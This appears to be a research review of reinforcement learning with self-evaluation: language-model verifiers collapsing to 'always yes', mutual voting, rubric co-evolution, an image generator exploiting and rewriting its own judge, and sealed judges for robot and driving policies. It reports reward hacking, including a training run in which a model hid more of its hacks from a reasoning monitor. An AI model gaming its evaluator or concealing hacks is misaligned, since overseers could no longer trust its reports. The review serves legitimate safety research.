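GRPO reinforces the effect of balancing. *CoVerRL* derives an update strength for each class that is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the verifier's probability of giving the right verdict on that class. If the verifier is right on 95 per cent of majority solutions but only 50 per cent of rare ones, the factors are 0.22 and 0.5, so training concentrates on the rare solutions, where the verifier is less accurate. But a verifier that rejects everything is never right on positive cases, so p is 0 for that class and the update vanishes. Balancing the classes can help prevent this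 collapse, but it can't reverse it once it is complete.

The evidence that balancing the classes prevented the collapse is suggestive at best. The method that collapsed also used an older training algorithm, PPO, and normalised its rewards differently. Pan and colleagues credit both the change of algorithm and the balanced classes.

### A verifier that accepts everything

An overly generous verifier does limited damage in *CoVerRL*, because it lets every question through the filter and training falls back to something like plain voting. The danger is much greater when the verifier's verdicts serve as the reward.

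In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied this case with Command R7B, a model of about 7 billion parameters. The task was to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". Another language model turned each instruction into a checklist beforehand. The verifier judged whether a response satisfied each item, yes or no, and responses that satisfied more items earned a higher reward. Simple rules can check the true requirements, so the researchers kept those rules out of training and used them to measure real success on the IFEval benchmark.

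When Command R7B acted as its own verifier without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent in 400 steps. The solver's objective does not favour better answers over more lenient marking. Dash and colleagues call this failure "always-yes collapse". Chen and Pan, who measured such damage directly in an image generator, call the broader problem "rewriting the judge".

*Soft-SVeRL* adds four safeguards.

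- **Repeated votes.** The model judges each checklist item several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
- **Gold examples.** The model also trains as a verifier on answers with known labels for each item. These are the only labels in the system that don't depend on its own verdicts.
- **Replay.** The program adds recent answers to the verifier's training data, labelled by the votes. An item counts as satisfied if at least 75 per cent of the votes are yes and as failed if at most 37.5 per cent are. The program skips anything in between. With three votes, a positive label therefore requires unanimity, while a single yes isn't enough to prevent a negative one.
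- **A penalty on yes votes.** If an answer fails any part of its checklist, training makes every yes vote for that answer less likely.

The last two safeguards have gaps. Replay, like any training on an evaluator's own verdicts, can reinforce confident mistakes. The penalty applies only to answers that the verifier has failed on at least one item, so it misses any trick that passes the whole checklist and would have no effect if the verifier accepted everything. It also discourages correct verdicts. If an answer about Paris has the required three bullet points but uses the banned word "travel", the verifier is penalized for confirming the bullet points. This may be why a weaker penalty worked better.

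| Verifier | Training steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.89% |
| Shared weights, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Shared, gold examples, 3 votes, strong penalty | 100 | 74.77% |
| Shared, gold examples, 3 votes, weaker penalty | 100 | 75.56% |
| Shared, gold examples, replay, 3 votes | 100 | 76.27% |
| Shared, gold examples, replay, 8 votes | 100 | 77.02% |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.83% |
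| Frozen GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.41% |
| Frozen GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.00% |

The basic version with gold examples gained less than one percentage point, from 73.89 to 74.77, or about five of the benchmark's 541 prompts. The best version gained only about three points. The protected runs lasted 100 steps, while the unprotected run, which collapsed, lasted 400, so it is unclear whether the safeguards would hold in a longer run.

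The frozen copy of the starting model produced no improvement, but it didn't cause a collapse. The two frozen outside verifiers did far better than any shared one. They are larger models that follow instructions better, so this is mostly evidence for using a good verifier, regardless of when it is trained. The shared verifier's small gains may not come from joint training, because the frozen copy had no gold examples to learn from. Training that copy on the gold examples before freezing it might have worked just as well, and would have removed the risk of always-yes collapse.

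### Two models that supervise each other

A policy can have a separate evaluator that is no stronger than itself. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models at the same time, without shared weights or reference answers. Each model attempts a question 12 times, and an attempt earns a reward if it matches the other model's majority answer. Neither model is trained as a verifier, so any benefit must come from using the other model's votes. Both evaluators keep changing because each is also a policy in training.

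A simplified analysis in the paper, which treats all wrong answers as the same, gives the conditions under which this should help. A model that trains on its own votes ends up always answering a particular question correctly if its initial probability of doing so is above 0.5, and always incorrectly if it is below. Two models that learn from each other at the same rate, with initial probabilities p and q, both end up always right if p + q is greater than 1 and always wrong if it is less. With initial probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, both models end up right, whereas the weaker one would end up wrong if it trained on its own votes.

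The same rule can also make a model worse. With starting values of 0.6 and 0.2, the first model would have become reliably right by itself, but together both become reliably wrong. If the starting values were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, training alone and mutual supervision would both end at an average accuracy of 50 per cent. Mutual supervision gives higher average accuracy only if, on questions where the models favour different answers, the one that is right usually favours its answer more strongly.

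In the experiments it did come out ahead. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over seven benchmarks in maths, coding and science.

| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.4% |
| Its own votes | 54.9% |
| Votes from Qwen2.5-3B, which doesn't learn in return | 55.8% |
| Votes from Qwen2.5-3B, with mutual training | 57.4% |
| Votes from Llama-3.1-8B, with mutual training | 58.2% |
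| Correct answers | 57.9% |

Votes from a separate model were slightly better than the policy's own, even though that model was smaller and started with an average score of only 42.1 per cent. Training the smaller model too added another 1.6 points. This gain may have come from keeping the evaluator up to date with the policy, or from the smaller model becoming more capable, since its own score rose to 47.8 per cent. Using a frozen copy of the improved model to train a new 7-billion-parameter policy would help to distinguish the two explanations.

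Differences between the models seem to matter, since lower agreement between their answers went with larger gains over self-voting across 12 runs. By the end of training, two models from the same family gave the same majority answer on 79.8 per cent of questions, compared with 68.4 per cent for models from different families. Agreement fell to 60.4 per cent when one of the two models also received reworded questions. A second copy of the same model is only partly independent because it starts with many of the same misconceptions.

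Self-voting also collapsed late in training, while mutual voting stayed stable. By the end, Yang and colleagues found a gap of about 22 percentage points between the two methods on a maths benchmark. In their main results, the gap on that benchmark between self-voting and the best mutual version of Qwen2.5-7B was only two points. Those results presumably come from before the collapse, in which case stopping in time would have avoided most of the damage. Because mutual training uses two models, the researchers also trained both models separately on their own votes to match the total computation, and mutual training still performed better.

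### Updating the evaluator when its scores stop differing

Developers who alternate between training the policy and training the evaluator also have to decide when to switch. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, compare a fixed schedule with one that responds to the rewards. Their system, RACE, divides the evaluator into two parts. A rubric generator, which shares its weights with the policy, writes weighted criteria for each prompt. A separate, frozen judge scores the policy's answers against those criteria.

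The researchers first examined a fixed schedule using Qwen3-8B and 100 test prompts. Between steps 200 and 800, the judge gave identical scores to every answer in 27 to 32 per cent of groups. By step 1,000 this share had risen to 44 per cent. GRPO learns only from differences in score within a group, so nearly half of the prompts provided no training signal. The average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 in the second half of training.

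Identical scores can mean that the answers are nearly identical or that the rubric is too crude to distinguish them. RACE measures how much the answers vary in wording and meaning, and ignores groups whose answers are too similar. When the answers vary but their scores do not, it treats the rubric as too crude and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for later. Rubric training begins when too many groups have scores that are both high and nearly equal, and it ends when the rubric generator stops improving.

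During rubric training, a new rubric earns more reward the further apart it scores the two saved answers, provided it keeps them in their original order. That order may mean very little, because if all the original scores were equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule decided which answer counts as better. The rubric generator is then rewarded for agreeing with an arbitrary choice, so a rubric can become better at separating answers without becoming better at recognising good ones.

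The results suggest that this didn't ruin the rubrics. According to Chen and colleagues, RACE beat the strongest fixed schedule on all eight tasks. Its rubrics also did better on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, two evaluator tests with known answers, after fewer training steps. But RACE also ignores uninformative groups and trains its rubrics on saved failures, so we can't credit its lead to better timing alone. Adding those two features to a fixed schedule would show how much the trigger contributes.

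The trigger can also miss a policy that has found a trick for getting high scores. It reacts when scores stop differing, but the policy's answers may still vary widely in score, with those that use the trick scoring highest. RACE would treat such a group of answers as informative and train the policy on it.

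## An image generator that scores its own pictures

When a verifier starts answering yes every time, as Dash and colleagues saw, the policy may have found outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts, or training may have made the verifier more lenient.

Chen and Pan measured these two effects (exploiting the judge and rewriting it) separately in an image generator. They call the result of either effect "self-verifier capture", meaning that the judge's score rises while independently measured quality falls.

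### Judging a picture before it becomes an image

*Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Tong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the main generator, Scale-RAE. Its language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reads the prompt. Its diffusion model, with 2.4 billion, then produces a latent, a grid of numbers that describes the picture in the format that a frozen image encoder uses. A decoder turns the latent into pixels.

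The language model has also learned to answer questions about pictures in this format, so it can inspect a latent without decoding it. Tong and colleagues used this to improve results at generation time. Chen and Pan use it as a reward. They give the language model the latent and the prompt, and measure how well the two match by the raw score the model assigns to the word "yes". A training step takes 2.5 seconds with this reward, compared with 7.4 seconds if the program decodes every picture and sends it to outside scorers.

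### Two scores and two judges

In each of 2,000 training steps, the generator makes 12 pictures for one caption and trains on their scores with GRPO. Training changes only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the language model and the diffusion model.

A shared judge scores pictures using the language model with its current adapter. A frozen judge uses the language model without the adapter, as it was before training. The policy has the same adapters in both cases, so any difference in the results must come from the judge.

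Chen and Pan also vary what the judge measures. The semantic score is the "yes" described above. The denoising score adds noise to the finished latent and measures how well the diffusion model can predict how to remove it, much as SMP scores a character's movement. The denoising score serves as a control. If every generator that rewards itself gets worse at following prompts, this version should get worse too.

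The researchers trained each of the four combinations with five random seeds and no KL penalty. They tracked quality with a panel of three outside scorers, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes all three as existing models for matching pictures with text, fine-tuned on human preferences. The researchers put the three scores on a common scale using pictures from the original generator, then averaged them. This average did not influence training in these runs.

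### Why stopping the gradient doesn't protect the judge

In every run, Chen and Pan treat each reward as a fixed number when they calculate the update. This safeguard prevents the training algorithm from increasing the reward by pushing the judge towards "yes". But the update still changes the language model's adapter, because the generator uses the language model to interpret the prompt. The shared judge then uses the changed adapter the next time it scores a picture.

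When the generator and the judge share a weight, updating it can reverse a judgement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the judge's score is w × objects + action, where the two terms measure how clearly a picture shows the requested objects and the requested action, and w is the shared weight. At w = 1, a faithful picture with objects = 1 and action = 1 scores 2, while a picture with very clear objects but the wrong action, with objects = 2 and action = −0.5, scores 1.5. An update then raises w to 2 because this helps the generator make pictures like the best ones in the last batch. The faithful picture now scores 3 and the wrong one scores 3.5.

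Almost any update to shared weights shifts the scores somewhat. The shift is harmful only if the judge gets worse at ranking good pictures above bad ones, so Chen and Pan measure that ability separately.

### Most of the damage also occurs with a frozen judge

The researchers tested the trained generators on two benchmarks not used in training. GenEval has 553 short prompts and checks whether pictures show the right objects, counts, colours and positions. DPG-Bench has 1,065 longer, more detailed prompts. The original generator scored 49.5 out of 100 on GenEval and 76.9 out of 100 on DPG-Bench. In the table, diversity is how much pictures for the same prompt vary, scaled so that the original generator is at 1.

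| Score and judge | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic, frozen | −7.6 | −3.0 | 0.91 |
| Semantic, shared | −9.4 | −3.9 | 0.85 |
| Denoising, frozen | −0.3 | – | 0.61 |
| Denoising, shared | −0.2 | – | 0.56 |

With the frozen semantic judge, the self-awarded score rose and the panel's score fell for every seed. The judge couldn't have changed, so the policy must have exploited blind spots the judge had from the start. The panel's score fell about four-fifths as much with the frozen judge as with the shared one.

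The trained generators' pictures still looked fine but followed the prompts less closely. In one example, a cat that should have been looking out of a window looked at the viewer instead. Three people compared pictures from the original and trained generators for 100 prompts, without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they judged the original more faithful to the prompt than the frozen-judge version 68 per cent of the time, and more faithful than the shared-judge version 74 per cent of the time. They had no clear preference on rendering quality. When they found the frozen-judge version less faithful, they cited the action or pose 41 per cent of the time and the wrong kind of object only 11 per cent of the time.

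The extra damage from rewriting is harder to quantify. The two semantic versions differ by only 1.8 points on GenEval, and Chen and Pan report standard errors of about one point for most of their other trained versions. The difference is much clearer in the panel's scores. In a follow-up experiment, the panel's score fell by 1.19 with a shared judge and 0.58 with a frozen one, and the ranges across seeds did not overlap.

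Chen and Pan rely mainly on a different statistic, the standardised rise in the judge's score minus the standardised change in the panel's. It was higher in all five shared runs than in any of the five frozen runs, which would happen by chance once in 252 times. But a shared judge's score can rise without any change in the pictures, so the statistic is better evidence that the judge changed than that the pictures got worse.

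The direct evidence of damage to the judge comes from a test the researchers fixed before training, with 300 prompts that each had one good and one bad picture. They measured AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that the judge scores the good picture above the bad one. A perfect judge gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. The shared judge fell from 0.812 to a median of 0.630, more than half the way to guessing. It did worst on near misses, at 0.585, but it also got worse at rejecting pictures made for a different prompt and pictures spoiled by noise. The frozen judge stayed at 0.812 because neither it nor the test had changed.

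The denoising versions hardly changed on GenEval, so a closed loop doesn't necessarily make a generator worse at following prompts. Their pictures became much less varied, however. These versions are also an imperfect control, because the policy may have optimised the denoising score much less. The self-awarded score rose by only 0.2 in the shared denoising version, compared with 3.8 in the shared semantic one.

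### A frozen judge that goes out of date

The frozen judge's constant AUC is misleading because it was measured on pictures from before training. Chen and Pan also compared the judge's ranking of the policy's current pictures with the panel's, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation fell from 0.76 at the start to 0.18 after 2,000 steps, by which time the policy's KL divergence from the original generator had reached about 12 nats. As with *Cooper*'s frozen reward model, a fixed test set did not reveal the decline.

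Part of the fall could be a statistical effect. Training favours pictures that the judge scores highly, which can narrow the range of its scores. A narrower range lowers the correlation even if the judge makes no new kinds of mistake. For normally distributed scores, halving the spread would reduce a correlation of 0.76 to about 0.5. For it to fall to 0.18, the spread would have to shrink to about a sixth of its original size, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

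The researchers then tried refreshing the judge on its own labels. They trained the policy for five rounds of 2,000 steps, with three seeds. Between rounds, the judge labelled the policy's latest pictures, trained on those labels and was frozen again. Agreement with the panel recovered after each refresh but soon fell again within every round. It peaked at 0.50 after the first refresh and at 0.19 after the fourth.

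The first refresh may have helped by making the judge's scores less erratic on unfamiliar pictures. The experiment did not include a version that refreshed the judge with outside labels on the same schedule. Later rounds started from a policy that had drifted further, so even a refresh with outside labels might have helped less over time. Wolf and colleagues got lasting improvements from refreshing a language model's evaluator with independent labels, but they restarted the policy each round.

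### Locking the judge and checking a few pictures

Chen and Pan propose a repair with two main parts. For the first 250 steps, the judge shares the policy's changing weights. The program then saves a copy of the judge and scores only with that copy while the policy continues to train. This largely prevents rewriting, but the saved copy still has blind spots, so the outside panel also scores a small share of the pictures. The panel's scores, which they call anchors, replace the judge's scores for those pictures.

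It isn't clear that the warm-up is worthwhile. Chen and Pan argue that it lets the judge keep up with the policy's early changes. Without anchors, though, the panel's score fell by 0.54 with the warmed-up judge and by 0.58 with one frozen from the start, a negligible difference. The warm-up did better on GenEval, where the score fell by 4.6 points, compared with 7.6 for the frozen judge in the main experiment. The warm-up also lowered the judge's AUC by about 0.06.

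A controller decides which pictures the panel sees. The shared version of the judge keeps changing after the lock, though it no longer sets the reward. For each picture, the controller subtracts the locked judge's score from the shared judge's. When these gaps are large compared with recent ones, it sends the panel the three pictures of the 12 with the largest positive gaps. If this happens in a quarter of the steps, the panel scores 1/16 of all pictures, or about 1,300 of the 21,000 made in the 1,750 steps after the lock. The program also uses the panel's corrections to adjust the scores of pictures the panel hasn't seen.

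This is a clever use of an otherwise harmful side effect, but the gap can't directly reveal a mistake that the judge made from the start, because the mistake appears in both versions and cancels out. Choosing pictures by the gap still beat choosing them at random by 1.3 GenEval points.

A third component makes the judge's own score harder to exploit. The locked judge scores four versions of each latent, one clean and three with increasing amounts of noise, and the program adds the scores. A picture therefore has to stay recognisable under noise to earn a high reward.

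The researchers repeated the main tests on Show-o2, a smaller generator with a different design. They also trained both generators with a strong alternative evaluator, the frozen outside model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which checked every picture against its prompt.

| Source of the reward | Share scored outside | Scale-RAE: GenEval / DPG | Show-o2: GenEval / DPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 49.5 / 76.9 | 73.0 / 85.0 |
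| Locked judge alone | 0 | 44.9 / 74.5 | 69.4 / 82.1 |
| Locked judge with anchors | 1/16 | 54.4 / 78.3 | 75.5 / 85.5 |
| The same, with noisy versions | 1/16 | 58.5 / 80.5 | 78.0 / 86.2 |
| The same, with the controller | 1/16 | 60.2 / 81.3 | 79.2 / 86.5 |
| The same, with the controller | 1/32 | 57.5 / 80.1 | 77.4 / 86.1 |
| Panel alone | All | 51.5 / 77.8 | 74.3 / 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone | All | 56.0 / 79.0 | 76.8 / 85.9 |

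Checking one picture in 16 turned a loss into a gain on both generators. The complete method also beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B on both benchmarks while sending far fewer pictures for outside scoring, although its lead on DPG-Bench with Show-o2 was barely statistically significant. Its advantage over Qwen2.5-VL-7B depends on the noisy versions. Without them, the locked judge with anchors scored slightly lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B in all four comparisons. The method still needed outside evidence even with noisy scoring. When the panel scored only one picture in 64 on a fixed schedule, Scale-RAE's GenEval score was 50.1, barely above where it started.

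The result at 1/32 is less certain. All four scores are higher than those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the differences on GenEval could be due to chance. Chen and Pan therefore claim only that the method is "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a set margin. Their margin is generous, at half the gap between Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the damaged generator trained with the locked judge alone. On DPG-Bench, this puts the pass mark below the original generator's score. However, the 1/32 result also passes under a much stricter margin that they tried.

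Using the panel for every picture worked worse than using it for a few. It raised the panel's score by 1.39, compared with 0.34 for the complete method, but Scale-RAE gained only two points on GenEval. This looks like ordinary overoptimisation of the panel. However, this version also dropped the generator's own judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of anchors.

A KL penalty did not work as a substitute for anchors. Chen and Pan tried seven strengths, and every run either raised the self-awarded score by less than the anchored version did or let the panel's score fall noticeably. A likely reason is that the exploits are ordinary-looking pictures. By the researchers' likelihood measure, these pictures were well within the range that the original generator commonly produces, so the penalty can't suppress them without also suppressing useful changes. But the researchers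 tested the penalty only with a shared judge, and a fairer comparison would combine it with a locked one.

### A panel that is also a learned model

The panel judges spatial relations poorly. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested its three members on pictures that each came with a correct and an incorrect description. On two tests where the descriptions differed in a spatial relation, the members chose correctly 49 to 52 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 89 and 97 per cent. The members were better than Qwen at predicting which pictures people preferred, scoring 62 to 66 per cent to Qwen's 57.

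The panel's three scorers are all guessing about spatial relations, the human raters' second most common complaint, and averaging their scores doesn't help. This may also explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B was a better reward than the panel when each scored every picture. The panel's anchors may have improved GenEval mostly through objects and colours, and a breakdown by type of prompt would show whether they did.

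The panel supplies the anchors for the repair and also the scores used in much of the diagnosis. Once training uses those scores, a rise in them is no longer independent evidence of better pictures. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that rewards of this kind are vulnerable to hacking because each measures only part of what makes a picture good. The findings therefore differ in how much outside support they have.

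| Finding | Evidence other than the panel |
|---|---|
| A frozen semantic judge leads to worse pictures | GenEval, DPG-Bench, human raters |
| A shared judge gets worse at ranking pictures | The 300 fixed pairs |
| A frozen judge goes out of date | None |
| Refreshes on the judge's own labels wear off | None |
| The complete repair improves the generator | GenEval, DPG-Bench |
| The complete repair beats Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 1/16 | GenEval, DPG-Bench, human raters |
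| A KL penalty can't replace anchors | None |

In the last human comparison, raters favoured the complete method over Qwen2.5-VL-7B for faithfulness to the prompt in 61 per cent of judgements that weren't ties. They saw pictures from only one training run of each version. Across all the human comparisons, the panel agreed with the majority of raters 76 per cent of the time, so the staleness measurements are probably right in direction, though their size may be off.

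The benchmarks are imperfect too. GenEval uses an object detector, and a model called CLIP to identify colours. PickScore and HPSv2 are also built on CLIP. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that GenEval's scores were within about three points of human judgement for older generators but up to 17.7 points too low for recent ones. *DynEval* (2026) gives examples of inaccurate scoring by DPG-Bench. Such errors matter less when comparing versions of the same generator, unless training changes the style of its pictures in a way that confuses the detector. GenEval also doesn't test actions, the raters' most common complaint, so it may understate the damage.

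### A generator that improved on its own scores

Self-scoring has also worked without any outside anchors. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (Pan, Li et al., 2026) trained X-Omni, a unified generator, with a reward based on how well the model can predict the words of the prompt from the picture. Its GenEval score rose from 68 to 81, and the model kept improving over 12,000 steps. Its scores on image-understanding tests hardly changed, so there is no sign that training damaged its ability to judge pictures.

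The reward may be harder to exploit than one based on a single "yes". If the prompt asks for two birds on the left, the picture has to make "two", "birds" and "left" all easy to predict. Removing words for number, colour or position from the prompt lowered the score. The policy could exploit the reward by writing the prompt in the picture, but the rise in GenEval suggests that it didn't rely on this.

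Pan and colleagues also used a KL penalty, which Chen and Pan did not. Their 50,000 training prompts described positions and quantities, much as GenEval's do, while Chen and Pan trained on ordinary photo captions and removed any that closely resembled the benchmarks' prompts. Part of X-Omni's gain may therefore come from training on prompts like GenEval's.

Sharing weights can improve the judge. *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement* (2025) found that training a model to generate better pictures could also make it better at understanding them. Its analysis suggests this happens when an update that makes wrong pictures less likely also makes misreadings less likely. In Scale-RAE, the updates evidently made misreadings more likely. Training Scale-RAE with the word-prediction reward on the same captions, once with a shared judge and once with a frozen one, would show whether the choice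 of score explains the difference.

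## Robot and driving policies approved by a judge inside or outside the loop

An evaluator can supply the training signal, and after a round of training it can decide whether the new policy should replace the old one. Engineers often use the same evaluator for both, as in Mutual-Taught, but then if the policy has learned to exploit one of the evaluator's mistakes, that mistake will probably also get the policy approved.

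In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) separate the two jobs. They ran the same training loops several times on simulated robot arms and simulated driving, changing which judge decided what to keep.

### A judge that training can't reach

Huang and colleagues call each round of the loop a generation. It has four steps.

1. The researchers fix the sealed judge, its pool of test conditions and the rule for drawing from that pool.
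2. The policy collects experience, a learned in-loop judge picks out the best of it, and the policy trains on those picks.
3. The old and new policies run on the same test conditions, and a statistical test compares their scores.
4. The new policy replaces the old one if the test finds a gain. Otherwise the program rolls back to the old policy.

The training program has no access to the sealed judge's data, parameters or schedule, and is told only whether the new policy was kept. In the comparison runs, the in-loop judge supplies the scores in step 3, and the sealed judge only records its own verdict. Because the in-loop judge picks the training data in every version, the sealed judge can reject a trained policy but can't improve the training.

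Secrecy matters because a signal can become less informative once it is used in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a language model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

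### Judge error and transfer gap

Suppose the in-loop judge reports that a new policy succeeds 10 percentage points more often than the old one, but the sealed judge finds that it succeeds 2 points less often. The in-loop judge may have scored the attempts wrongly. Or it may have scored them correctly, and the improvement doesn't extend to other conditions. Huang and colleagues separate these explanations by also measuring the true gain on the loop's own evaluation data:

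reported gain − sealed gain = (reported gain − true gain on the loop's data) + (true gain on the loop's data − sealed gain)

The first bracket is the judge error and the second is the transfer gap. If the true gain on the loop's data is 6 points, the 12-point discrepancy consists of 4 points of judge error and 8 points of transfer gap. A more accurate in-loop judge could remove the judge error but not the transfer gap.

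Computing the split requires true scores, which the simulators provide. The loop itself never uses them to calculate its reported gain.

### A test that can stop at any time

Evaluation is expensive, so engineers making the decision in step 3 would like to stop as soon as the result is clear. But if they keep checking an ordinary confidence interval and stop once it excludes zero, each check adds another chance of accepting a false gain. Huang and colleagues measured this on driving comparisons constructed to contain no gain. When they checked a standard interval after every ten recordings, they found false gains in 5.9 per cent of the comparisons, rather than the intended 2.5 per cent.

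The sequential test treats the evidence as winnings in a betting game. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with one unit of money and looks only at conditions where exactly one of the two policies succeeds. Each time, the gambler bets half the money on the new policy, so the total is multiplied by 1.5 if that policy wins and by 0.5 if it loses. If the two policies are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely and the expected total stays at 1.

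Under a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 units in such a fair game is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. Eight wins in a row would bring the gambler to 25.6 units. That would be strong evidence that the game wasn't fair and the new policy is better, even if the gambler had checked the total after every bet and could have stopped at any point.

The real test adjusts its stakes to earlier results and bets in both directions against every possible size of the gain. The sizes it hasn't yet ruled out form an interval. The test accepts the new policy if the whole interval lies above zero and rejects it if the whole interval lies below zero. If the evaluation budget runs out first, the result is undecided and the program rolls back. The chance of accepting a policy that isn't better, or rejecting one that isn't worse, is at most 5 per cent per generation.

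This bound assumes that the test conditions are independent of each other and of both policies. Sealing the conditions keeps them independent of the policies by preventing either policy from training on them, which could produce a real gain there and nowhere else. The conditions weren't fully independent of each other, because the researchers drew them without replacement from a limited pool. In simulations of the robot-arm sampling, the test wrongly accepted at most 1.2 per cent of policies without a gain. Five such generations would contain at least one false acceptance 5.7 per cent of the time.

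### Soup cans at the edge of the basket

The robot arm had to put a can of soup, a packet of cream cheese or a bottle of barbecue sauce into a basket. The three starting policies succeeded 49 to 75 per cent of the time. In each generation, the policy made 300 new attempts, a success classifier judged each one from its final camera images, and the policy trained only on the attempts labelled successful. The classifier gave an all-or-nothing reward, much as in HIL-SERL, but then retrained on its own labels. The sealed judge was the simulator's record of whether the object ended up in the basket.

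Each row of the table covers 45 new policies, from nine runs of five generations each. The sealed judge defines what counts as a gain or a loss, so its own row cannot contain mistakes.

| Deciding judge | Policies kept | Worse policies kept | Real gains rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed judge, up to 1,000 pairs | 12 | – | – |
| Classifier, 300 pairs | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| True success, 300 pairs | 13 | 0 | 1 |

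The classifier made both false-positive and false-negative errors but did reasonably well overall. On new random seeds, its final policies succeeded 21 percentage points more often than the starting policies, compared with 18 points for those that the sealed judge approved. On new starting positions, the gains shrank to 2 points for the classifier and 6 for the sealed judge. Even a gain confirmed by the sealed judge therefore holds mainly for conditions like those in its pool.

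The classifier's mistakes probably came both from its labels and from having fewer attempts to compare. Huang and colleagues conclude from the third row that the labels were the cause rather than the number of attempts, but the version in that row also replaced the sequential test with a more sensitive one that analyzes the data only once. When they replayed the classifier's runs and changed one thing at a time, using true labels altered 6 of the 45 decisions and allowing more pairs altered 8.

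In the worst case of failures that resembled successes, the classifier accepted 65 of a new policy's 196 failures, though the object never reached the goal region in any of the 65. Pictures of two of them show the gripper still holding the can at the near edge of the basket, and the final image differs from a success by only a few pixels. The original classifier, frozen before the loop began, scored these two failures 0.96 and 0.95, while the refreshed one scored them 0.73 and 0.88. The policy had therefore exposed a mistake that was there from the start, and retraining on self-made labels had not corrected it.

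In another run, retraining the classifier introduced a new error. The policy did so well in one generation that its collected attempts included no failures. After training on these attempts, the classifier accepted all 36 of the next policy's failures, while the frozen classifier accepted none of them. The same kind of error affected three generations of that run.

A classifier trained only on successes can minimise its loss by labelling every attempt a success, so here the policy's success removed the failures the classifier needed. This can happen even if the policy doesn't exploit the classifier. Keeping old failures in the training data, as *DrS* does, would be an obvious remedy, though Huang and colleagues didn't test it. It also wouldn't help with the cans at the edge of the basket unless someone labelled those attempts correctly.

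### What refreshing the classifier changed

Huang and colleagues compared the two schedules directly by replaying all 114 generations of their robot arm experiments using verdicts from the classifier that was frozen before the loop. Only 7 decisions changed, and every run would have kept the same policy, including some that continued for eight generations.

Four of the seven were in runs where the classifier made the decision. In each of these, the new policy was worse than the old one.

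| Change in true success rate | Failures among 300 attempts | Accepted by refreshed classifier | Accepted by frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15.3 points | 89 | 46% | 10% |
| −35.0 points | 97 | 53% | 7% |
| −13.6 points | 36 | 100% | 0% |
| −22.6 points | 68 | 100% | 0% |

With the frozen classifier, the test would have rejected all four policies. With the refreshed classifier, the test was undecided, and the loop still rolled back only because it discards a new policy when the test is undecided. If it had kept policies unless the test rejected them, refreshing the classifier would have let through four substantial losses.

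The other three changes were in runs where the sealed judge decided what to keep, so the classifier's verdict couldn't affect the outcome. In two of the three, the new policy was a real improvement, and each version of the classifier would have accepted one of these two policies and left the other undecided.

This comparison replays recorded attempts, so it doesn't show exactly what would have happened with a frozen classifier in the loop. A frozen classifier would also have chosen the training data, which could have changed how the policies developed. The difference would probably have been small at first, because the two classifiers disagreed on at most one of the 300 collected attempts in 98 of the 114 generations, and never on more than 12. They disagreed much more about the attempts used to evaluate new policies, on up to 68 of 300.

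Refreshing the classifier on its own labels brought no visible benefit and sometimes did harm, which is a fair argument against doing it. The result provides little evidence for or against refreshing with independent labels, which was the deciding factor in several of the language-model experiments.

Replacing the classifier with a larger, general-purpose model didn't solve the problem either. Huang and colleagues showed the recorded attempts to four vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and to a reward model built for robots. None accepted the 36 failures that the refreshed classifier had wrongly accepted, but three of the five accepted more of the 196 look-alikes than the loop's classifier did. Qwen3-VL-32B, the largest, accepted only 3 per cent of the look-alikes but rejected 31 per cent of real successes. The classifier's verdicts led to the same decision as the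 true results in 35 of 38 recorded generations, while no other model's verdicts did so in more than 27.

### A driving critic that learns from itself

For driving, Huang and colleagues used NAVSIM, a simulator that replays recorded drives and scores each planned path from 0 to 1, using rules that cover collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. They trained a starting policy on recordings from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The sealed judge scored new policies in Boston, where the loop never trained.

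In each generation, the policy proposed 20 paths for each of 20,000 camera frames. A learned critic predicted each path's score and picked the best. The policy then trained on the picked paths, mixed with examples of human driving.

The researchers refreshed the critic in two ways. In the first, they calculated the true scores of the proposals on 2,000 frames and retrained the critic on all the true scores collected so far. In the second, they trained the critic to prefer the path it had already picked over the others. Like the self-labelled refreshes of the image judge, the second method adds no evidence about whether the pick was right.

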